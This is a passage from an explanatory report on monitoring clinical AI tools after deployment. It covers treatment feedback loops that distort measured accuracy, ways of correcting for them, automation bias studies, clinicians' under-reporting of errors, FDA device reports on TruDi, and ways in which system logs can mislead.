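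A calibration chart would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But the team may mistake this for ordinary drift and retrain the model, which will then predict 20% and fit the new data perfectly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of this cycle involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A patient has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% survival.

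van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If they treated no one and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC means that the treatment helps. If they treated everyone and now treat only high-risk patients, a falling AUC means that the low-risk patients are worse off without treatment. The same chart can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before.

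Their more surprising result is that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. A model of this kind that improves care should therefore become miscalibrated. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an unchanged mix of patients. Real hospitals also already treat some patients and not others, so these rules are not suitable for diagnosing a live system. Still, they show that steady accuracy does not prove a system safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the FDA's guiding principles call for monitoring after deployment but focus on predictive performance.

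### Withholding the output from a random few

The most direct remedy is to hide the output for some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. If the hospital in the example hid 100 of the 1,000 flags, about 30 of those patients would deteriorate. The 95% range around that rate would be about 21% to 40%, which excludes the 15% suggested by the treated patients' records.

The method assumes that clinicians care for these patients as they would have without the system. Clinicians still spot some of the deterioration themselves, so the hospital learns the risk under ordinary care, which is usually what the model was trained to predict. The assumption weakens over time if nurses learn from the alerts which signs to look for and start checking every patient for them.

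If nobody else notices the danger, hiding 100 flags would lead to about 15 deteriorations that treatment would have prevented. Withholding flags therefore does the most harm when the alert works best. Feng and colleagues consider withholding the best approach statistically, but say that its ethics need examination and that hospital quality improvement usually considers only minor departures from standard care. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding only flags just above the threshold, but it would then learn only about those patients.

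In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) used simulated patients to study a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, after which a clinician may book a follow-up appointment within five days. They randomised who got an appointment, with odds that still favoured the recommended choice. When the model's performance declined for patients with an appointment, which was the less common choice, this detected the decline sooner than without randomisation. When performance declined for patients without an appointment, detection took longer, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

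### Modelling the treatment

If withholding is unacceptable, the hospital can try to calculate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose doctors treat most of the 1,000 flagged patients but not all, and treat those who look ill more often:

| Flagged patients | Number | Treated | Untreated | Events among untreated | Weight | Estimated events if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
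| Look ill | 600 | 540 | 60 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Look well | 400 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 54 | | 300 |

Of the 260 untreated patients, 54 deteriorated, or 21%. That is too low, because doctors mostly left the healthier patients untreated. The weights correct for this. Only one in ten of the patients who looked ill went untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts as ten, and the estimate returns to 300 events, or 30%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It resembles weighting a stratified audit sample, except that an auditor chooses the sampling rates, whereas the hospital has to estimate them from what doctors did.

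The calculation needs two assumptions. First, the record must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody writes down that a patient looks ill, the hospital can't form the two rows and is left with 21%. Second, some patients of every kind must go untreated. If doctors had treated all 600 patients who looked ill, no weight could recover the missing 240 events. Feng and colleagues, citing Lenert's article, warn that the second assumption is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate. Even in the example, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 22% to 38%, because it depends heavily on 24 events.

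No patient loses an alert under this method, so it raises little ethical concern, but the hospital can't verify the first assumption from its own data. The hospital also needs a period after launch to learn how doctors respond to the output, and the chart isn't yet in use during that time.

In the readmission simulation, a chart that ignored treatment was the quickest to raise an alarm when performance fell for all patients, but among the slowest in other scenarios. It was quick in the first case partly because the apparent positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. The most sensitive charts checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, given the treatment they received. These charts need no weights, but with ordinary hospital data they still assume that doctors did not act on important information missing from the record.

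A simpler approach is to chart only the untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk over time, instead of tracking one overall accuracy figure. The method works if, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. It also works if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. In the example, 21% would then be the wrong risk, but a later rise to 28% would still mean that the true risk had gone up.

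The second condition fails if doctors change how they choose whom to treat. A doctor who suspects that the model has got worse may rely more on her own impression, just when the hospital most needs the chart. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a shift at the same time as a real change in risk, the chance of detecting the real change fell by 30%. The alarm came much later when doctors trusted the model too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the change was concentrated in the highest-risk patients. Few of the affected patients then remained untreated.

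The team also ran its method on records from a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method can therefore run on hospital data, but those data can't be used to check whether the assumptions held.

Developers can also build a model that predicts a patient's risk both with and without treatment. The hospital then compares the predictions for each option with the outcomes of patients who received it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models in principle, but the models ideally need data from randomised trials. Without trial data, they depend on the same unverifiable assumption about unrecorded factors. The same paper suggests an easier check, which is to measure how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If calibration worsens while adherence is high, a plausible explanation is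 that the recommended care is preventing the predicted outcomes, and the hospital has a reason to investigate before it switches the model off.

### Watching a surrogate outcome

A surrogate is an earlier or more easily measured outcome used in place of the one of interest. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to five days, mainly to shorten the wait for outcomes. They don't require the surrogate to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm does less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

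A shorter gap between prediction and outcome also gives treatment less time to act, but that may not be enough. For example, when an alarm predicts low blood pressure within half an hour, staff can give fluids or drugs and prevent the episode. A surrogate outcome removes the bias only if treatment can't change the surrogate. For a sepsis alert, one candidate is a blood culture taken before the first antibiotic. This still introduces verification bias, because doctors are more likely to order cultures for patients with an alert. The hospital could avoid that by taking cultures from a random sample of patients, but this would mean extra blood tests for people who may not need them. Without evidence that a surrogate tracks patients' risk without treatment, it is better used as an early warning than as a measure of accuracy.

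### Counting only predictions made before clinicians acted

Another remedy is to discard every prediction made after clinicians had begun to respond. The best-known example is *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which examined the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and the researchers used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis.

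| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The middle row still looks better than chance because in 85% of sepsis cases an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the model could draw on what clinicians had already done. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The model's first version used antibiotics as an input. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients when used in different workflows. This doesn't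 contradict the study, because Kamran's team measured how well the model ranked patients, not whether its alerts helped them.

Some of the fall may come from the method. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Those who never had a relevant order therefore had far longer to receive one high score, which could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model contained some information. The AUC measured for this model depends heavily on such choices of method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external validations of the model's first version have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

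Later studies partly support the finding. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%, and its median warning time was zero minutes. The second version did much better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The collapse that Kamran's team found in one model therefore doesn't apply to sepsis prediction in general.

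The size of the drop also depends on definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping the evaluation at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made little or no difference under three definitions of sepsis. Under one of these, Sepsis-3, stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUC to 0.75. An order is only a proxy for recognition, because doctors may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis, or suspect it before they order anything.

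The formal onset of sepsis is a worse proxy. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts sepsis five hours before that point could therefore still alert clinicians after they would have started treatment.

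This remedy raises no ethical problem, since it only involves reanalysing existing records. But it addresses a different bias from the one in the worked example. It keeps predictions of what clinicians already knew from counting towards a model's accuracy, but it can't correct for events that treatment prevented. If an early alert leads to antibiotics and the patient never meets the criteria, the alert still counts as false.

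A live alert can also inflate the model's measured performance. If it prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the prediction counts as ahead of the doctor, even if she would have ordered the test ten minutes later anyway. Alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the multicentre study identified suspected infection from a culture and antibiotics ordered within a few days of each other. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient will be recorded as having sepsis and the prediction will be counted as correct. The second version was sending live alerts at all four health systems, so its figures could contain errors in both directions.

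### Randomised and stepped comparisons

van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test. The hospital randomly gives some wards or clinicians access to the system and compares patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Randomising whole wards prevents a doctor from applying what she learns from one patient's alert to the patient in the next bed. In a stepped comparison, every ward eventually gets the system, in random order, so none goes without it permanently.

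If the system also runs in shadow mode on the wards that don't yet have access, the trial can measure accuracy and benefit together. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for the patients it flags on both kinds of ward. If 30% deteriorate on the shadow wards and 15% on the wards with alerts, the model is well calibrated and the alerts halve the risk. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from other changes, such as the pandemic, which altered the mix of patients behind the sepsis alerts. A stepped comparison reduces this problem but still has to adjust for time, because more wards have the system in later months.

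The comparison assumes that randomisation has made the groups similar and that staff who move between wards don't apply what they learned from the system on wards without it. With only a few wards, the groups can differ a lot by chance. Patients on the waiting wards may miss a helpful alert, though this is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alert helps. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are often costly and can take several years, by which time patients or practice may have changed.

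The case for trials rests on the logic of randomisation, and neither paper reports a trial. The main weakness of a trial for monitoring is that it ends. Once a trial has shown a benefit, the hospital will probably give every ward the alerts, and it will then have no wards without alerts to compare against, which it would need to detect later drift.

### Systems that escape the problem

Balcarcel and colleagues borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's distinction between predictions that can change what they predict and those that can't. A forecast of higher oil prices can set off buying that raises the price, but a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A tool that detects disease on an image is like the weather forecast. If an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, a chest drain placed an hour later doesn't remove it from the image. The same is true of bleeding on a head CT. An AI scribe's draft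 doesn't change what was said at the visit either, so a reviewer can compare it with a recording.

AI systems that read medical images can still influence the labels used to measure their accuracy, either through verification bias or because the radiologist has seen the output. An expert can address both problems by rereading a random sample of the images blind. This is possible because the images still exist, but there is no such evidence of a deterioration that was prevented.

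Whether a system's effect on care distorts its measured accuracy depends on the question the system answers, not the kind of data it uses. A tool that finds cancer on today's mammogram does not have this problem, but one that uses the same image to predict cancer over the next five years may. A high score could lead to extra scans, which would find some cancers that would otherwise have come to light only after the five years, and the model would appear more accurate than it was. A risk score that predicts a preventable event also does not have the problem as long as nobody acts on it, as in shadow mode.

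## Do clinicians notice and report the system's errors?

A hospital hears about an AI error from a clinician only if the clinician has information that could expose the error and notices it. The clinician then has to attribute the error to the AI, rather than to the patient, a colleague or their own judgement, and report it.

Some errors drop out at each step, and some kinds drop out more often than others. The table shows what happens to 100 false alarms and 100 misses by the pneumothorax detector in the invented hospital, using invented rates.

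| Step | False alarms left | Misses left |
|---|---|---|
| The detector makes the error | 100 | 100 |
| The error is visible | 90 (90%) | 30 (30%) |
| Someone notices it | 72 (80% of those) | 15 (50% of those) |
| They attribute it to the AI | 65 (90% of those) | 6 (40% of those) |
| They report it | 3 (5% of those) | 1 (20% of those) |

The detector makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses, but the hospital receives about three reports of false alarms for each report of a miss. A simpler form would help only with the last step, reporting. Even if clinicians reported every miss that they attributed to the detector, the hospital would hear about only 6 in 100 misses.

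### What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians wrong advice, usually on written cases or old images, and counting how many follow it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly, 457 clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. The standard model with its explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The explanations should have exposed the bias, because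 they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. However, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy.

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

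Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

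Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error, and the Stanford work on brain bleeds found that several models can be wrong together.

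### Errors that come with a citation

Clinicians can also check the sources that a system cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

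Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The cases that matter most for monitoring are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong:

| Physician's view of CORA's citations | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 23 (92%) |

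The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations, so the table can't prove that the citations changed their minds. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, in nearly half of these cases the physician looked at the evidence for a wrong answer and thought it supported the answer, which makes the physician unlikely to report an error.

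### How often this happens in more realistic conditions

Pathologists have resisted wrong advice better than most of these results suggest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists adopted the error and lost accuracy as a result in 12 of those 120.

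In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. The paper reports the 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias, but that is a share of all AI-supported assessments, including those with correct advice, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but when the bias occurred under time pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

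The results differ partly because the experiments were designed differently. In the mammography and chatbot studies, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong in the part of the test that contained errors, compared with 2% in the lung pathology trial. Frequent errors could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where a tool may have been right for weeks. But participants in a test have no patient to examine and nobody to ask, which could make them rely on the AI more. The studies show that clinicians sometimes give up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, but they don't provide a rate that a hospital could apply to its own tool.

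Nobody plants errors in routine use, so a hospital can only track how often clinicians disagree with the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed more than 100,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. This fall alone can't show whether they had learned when to trust the tool or had started checking it less carefully, and the same is true of the rising acceptance rate at one NHS trust in the chest X-ray trial.

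### When no alert appears

Clinicians can notice false alarms more easily than missed cases. A nurse who gets an alert about a patient who is eating lunch and feels well has a reason to doubt it. When the system misses a patient, she has no alert to compare with what she sees, so she can spot the failure only if she knows that the system should have sent one.

A nurse usually can't tell when the system has failed to raise an alert. Suppose a hospital's system alerts staff only when a patient's predicted risk reaches 20%. Patients with risks of 19% and 2% then look the same to the ward. If a broken laboratory feed has lowered the first patient's score from 30%, nothing on the nurse's screen shows that an alert is missing. Rule-based alerts have had the same problem. In one case, advice on imaging orders stopped for four days and nobody complained.

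Clinicians may also take the absence of a prediction as a sign that there is nothing to find. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined a system that withholds some of its predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, and this inference by clinicians is one plausible explanation for the increase.

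A human reader who examines every case provides some protection, because she can catch the software's errors without suspecting it. Respiratory Therapy describes a study of more than 32,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, in which the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans. The software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, which the radiologists found by reading the scans as usual. Their routine reports therefore contained evidence of the software's misses, whether or not anybody filed an incident form.

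*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI issue the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. UK law currently forbids this because a human operator must sign the report. If the law changed, hospitals could no longer run discrepancy audits on these X-rays, because there would be no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. Adverse-event reports would probably be a poor substitute, according to the article, since reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

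Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 films are abnormal, and the AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. (The article cites specificities of 28% to 67% for systems with a sensitivity above 99%.) The AI would report 3,530 films as normal, including 30 abnormal ones that no radiologist would see. The doctor who ordered the film might look at it, but alongside a report of normal findings. The article's proposed workflow would let her ask for a radiologist's opinion, which helps only if she already has doubts. Otherwise the error may stay hidden until the patient comes back with more advanced disease, and even then it would be found only if somebody thought to check the old film.

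### Blaming the AI or blaming oneself

A clinician can reject one output after another without concluding that the system has broken. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using a heart-sound classifier that they made fail in stages. They told 48 participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, then asked them to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's accuracy was 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue.

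The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong every time in the last block, so the participants rejected its advice 58% of the time. Yet after the experiment only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability.

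Half of the participants had to classify each recording alone before they saw the AI's answer. This didn't help, though it is often proposed as a way to keep people alert. In the last block, this group scored 52% after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence in their own judgement fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned themselves before they questioned a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

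The participants worked in a laboratory without a patient to examine, and more than a third of them were final-year medical students. The AI also got worse far faster than it normally would through drift. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, because clinicians would have to compare this month's outputs with their memory of last year's.

Clinicians on a ward can also think of more reasons why an apparent error might not be the system's fault. A doctor who sees no flag on an X-ray with an obvious pneumothorax may assume the film hasn't reached the software yet. If an AI scribe adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, a doctor who signs the note two hours later may think she has forgotten hearing about it.

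Uncertainty of this kind may explain some of the results of a survey that ECRI published in August 2026, when it extended its reporting network to AI. Most of the 124 respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Asked whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, because one respondent may have seen ten outputs and another ten thousand. The results suggest, however, that many people responsible for safety could not tell whether their hospital had a problem.

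### Why clinicians don't report errors they have noticed

Clinicians often fix an error themselves and then have little reason to report it. A doctor who deletes an invented symptom from a draft note has protected her patient, and a report would take her several more minutes and benefit somebody else. Reporting can also feel risky. *ECR*, Carey's news report on a session at a European radiology congress in March 2026, describes attendees who worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against the radiologist. If the AI turns out to have been right, the recorded rejection is evidence that the radiologist missed a finding.

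Sergey Morozov, a speaker at the session, described a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI result within their image-viewing system. He added that somebody would need to check the rejections. The Saudi study of drug alerts, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, shows why this check is needed. Its alerts date from 2015 to 2017 and followed written rules, but a hospital that records overrides of an AI system has the same difficulty interpreting them.

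Physicians in the two hospitals overrode 4.23 million alerts, 95% of the total. Of these overrides, 43% were marked only "physician approved override" and another 38% had the menu choice "no overridden reason selected", so about four in five had no recorded reason. After the researchers removed meaningless strings from the free text, about 4,300 usable comments remained, or roughly one for every thousand overrides.

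The override itself was no better as a sign of error. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts against the patients' records. They judged that 80% had appeared when the rules said they should, and that physicians had been right to override 79%. In many cases the alert worked as designed and the physician was right to reject it, because the rule didn't fit that patient. Wrongful overrides were concentrated in drug allergies, where the pharmacists thought physicians had been wrong to override 35 of 74 alerts. A hospital that counted each override as a complaint about the alert would count those 35 as evidence against alerts that may have been correct.

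The sample included similar numbers of most alert types, but duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts, so these percentages don't apply to overrides in general.

### Agree-or-disagree buttons

Clicking a button in the reporting software takes much less effort than typing a comment, but the clicks may be inaccurate. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, an article by Balci on the website of the vendor deepc, summarises a talk by Geraldine Dean, AI lead at Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust. Her team examined a dataset in which the radiologists and the AI were known to agree on every case, but the radiologists' clicks recorded agreement on only 70% of them.

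Her team also studied about 1,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism. A language model read the AI's outputs and the radiologists' reports and recorded whether each indicated a clot. The resulting figures were closer than the clicks to a reference standard set by four independent radiologists. Balci doesn't give the figures or say how much closer they were, and deepc sells monitoring software, so this is weaker evidence than a published study would be.

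The result is plausible, though. A radiologist takes care over her report because other doctors will act on it, while nothing happens to the patient if she clicks the wrong button. She might also click "disagree" because the AI marked the wrong branch of an artery, even though she and the AI both found a clot.

Errors on this scale would hide real changes. Suppose the missing 30% were all mistaken "disagree" clicks, and that radiologists always click correctly when they disagree. If true disagreement doubled from 2% to 4% of scans, recorded disagreement would rise only from 31.4% to 32.8%. With 1,000 clicks in each period, a hospital couldn't distinguish that rise from chance. Dean also doubts that the button will work for tools that produce many findings per scan, because a radiologist can't reasonably confirm each one.

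Using a language model to extract the radiologist's answer from her report avoids careless clicks but not automation bias. If she accepts the AI's wrong answer and writes it in her report, the language model will correctly record that she and the AI agree.

### Reports to the FDA and the TruDi system

Reports that leave the hospital can end up in public databases. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices, and Reuters used them to examine the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system's software would now use a machine-learning algorithm.

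In the roughly three years the system was on the market before that, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. In one case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

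Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" in an operation where something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and it notes that FDA reports may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes.

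An increase from 8 reports to 100 sounds like strong evidence against the new software. Whether it is depends on how many operations used the system and what share of problems people reported, and the reports contain neither number. The table uses invented figures for both:

| Invented scenario | Operations before and after AI | Share of problems reported, before and after | True problems per 1,000 operations, before and after |
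|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 10,000 and 10,000 | 10% and 10% | 8 and 100 |
| Surgeons used TruDi far more | 10,000 and 125,000 | 10% and 10% | 8 and 8 |
| Use grew, and so did reporting | 10,000 and 50,000 | 10% and 25% | 8 and 8 |

In all three rows, the number of reports rises from 8 before the change to 100 after it. The system became more than twelve times as dangerous in the first row, but its safety didn't change in the other two. Reporting might well have increased, because surgeons may be quicker to suspect a device when they know it has new software.

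Even the true rate of injuries wouldn't establish their cause, because surgeons sometimes injure arteries or puncture the skull base in sinus operations without any AI. To find out whether the algorithm contributed, an investigator would need to compare similar operations done with the old and new software, or replay the recorded positions from the operations that went wrong.

The content of a report can be more useful than the number of reports. According to Reuters, one report about Sonio Detect, an AI tool for prenatal ultrasound, alleges that the software mislabels fetal structures and assigns them to the wrong body parts. The manufacturer can test this by running the software on the same images. An injury report that doesn't describe what the screen showed is much harder to investigate.

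Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because a company or regulator has decided that a device needs correcting. Reuters cites a research letter in JAMA Health Forum that linked 60 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall may concern a part of the device other than the AI, so these figures don't show how often the AI was at fault.

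### Does a report only need to raise a signal?

Defenders of clinicians' reports can accept nearly all of this. In their view, a report only needs to prompt someone to investigate, even if it can't show how large the problem is. The TruDi reports, for example, don't show that the AI injured anyone, but a hundred reports, many about misplaced instruments, are enough reason to investigate.

How well the defence works depends on the number of errors. Suppose clinicians report 1 miss in 100, as in the invented example, and that each report is independent of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ after *n* misses:

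| Misses caused by the fault | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A fault that causes hundreds of errors will probably be discovered even if clinicians report very few of them, but on average 100 patients would be affected before the first report. A rarer fault will more likely than not go unreported at any one hospital.

The calculation also assumes that somebody could have noticed each error. If a system reads normal films without a radiologist, or everyone who checks a wrong answer accepts it, the chance of a report may be close to zero however many errors occur. An absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence that a system is safe, especially when the concern is missed disease. Somebody also has to read the reports that do arrive and look into the cause. The Boston hospitals that stored years of angry override comments had not arranged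 for anyone to do this.

Pooling reports across hospitals helps detect rare faults that clinicians can see. If 50 hospitals each had 20 misses from the same fault, the hospitals would have 1,000 misses and about ten reports in total. Somebody could recognise the pattern if all ten reports went to the same place and named the product and its version.

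## Can the system's own records be trusted?

A log can be wrong about events even when it has an entry for every step it should cover, and it can also lack an entry for something that happened. Investigators turn to the log when clinicians report so few errors, and they often treat it as the neutral account of what happened. The log's reliability matters most when someone uses a gap in the records to accuse a clinician, as prosecutors in Wales did with two nurses.

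### Six ways a tidy log can mislead

| Fault | Invented clinical example | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the event | The logging server restarts at night while sepsis alerts still reach the ward | The nurse who remembers an alert is wrong |
| Clocks disagree | The X-ray viewer's clock runs six minutes ahead of the AI server's | The radiologist saw the AI's flag before she read the film |
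| The model version is missing or wrong | A vendor updates a lung-nodule tool, but the log keeps the old version number | The patient's nodule has grown |
| A later value replaces the input | The laboratory corrects a lactate result three hours after the model used it | The model miscalculated the risk |
| Maintenance alters the record | A technician merges two patients' files by mistake, which moves an old alert to the wrong patient | The ward ignored an alert about this patient |
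| "Displayed" doesn't mean seen | An alert opens on a tablet that nobody is holding | The doctor saw the warning and did nothing |

Small clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the AI server records a flag at 10:02, and the image viewer records that the radiologist opened the film at 10:05. If the viewer's clock is six minutes fast, she opened it at 9:59, before the flag. An auditor who trusted both times would wrongly conclude that the AI could have influenced her from the start.

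Overwriting an input can make a correct calculation look like a fault. If the laboratory reports a wrong lactate result, the model may correctly calculate a risk of 27% from it. When the laboratory's correction later replaces that result in the record, an auditor who reruns the model with the corrected value gets 14%, and the software seems to have malfunctioned.

Version labels can be wrong even on a platform designed to record them. The PACS-AI team audited its model registry and found one model whose descriptive file listed the wrong type of scan and several whose trained parameters were missing. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, none of the affected models had reached clinicians.

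The same platform can deliver many more results than clinicians consult. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the angiography models processed 413 studies in about seven weeks, or roughly 260 a month. After six months of use, clinicians were consulting a model's result in about 110 procedures a month. The periods may not match exactly, but counting every delivered result as seen would probably have given more than twice the true figure.

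### Comparing a log with what an observer sees

A hospital can measure this kind of error by having someone watch clinicians at work. Suppose an observer, whose watch matches the server's clock, follows nurses through 200 alerts:

| | Observer saw the nurse read it | Observer saw that she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows the alert as opened | 85 | 15 |
| Log shows it as unopened | 20 | 80 |

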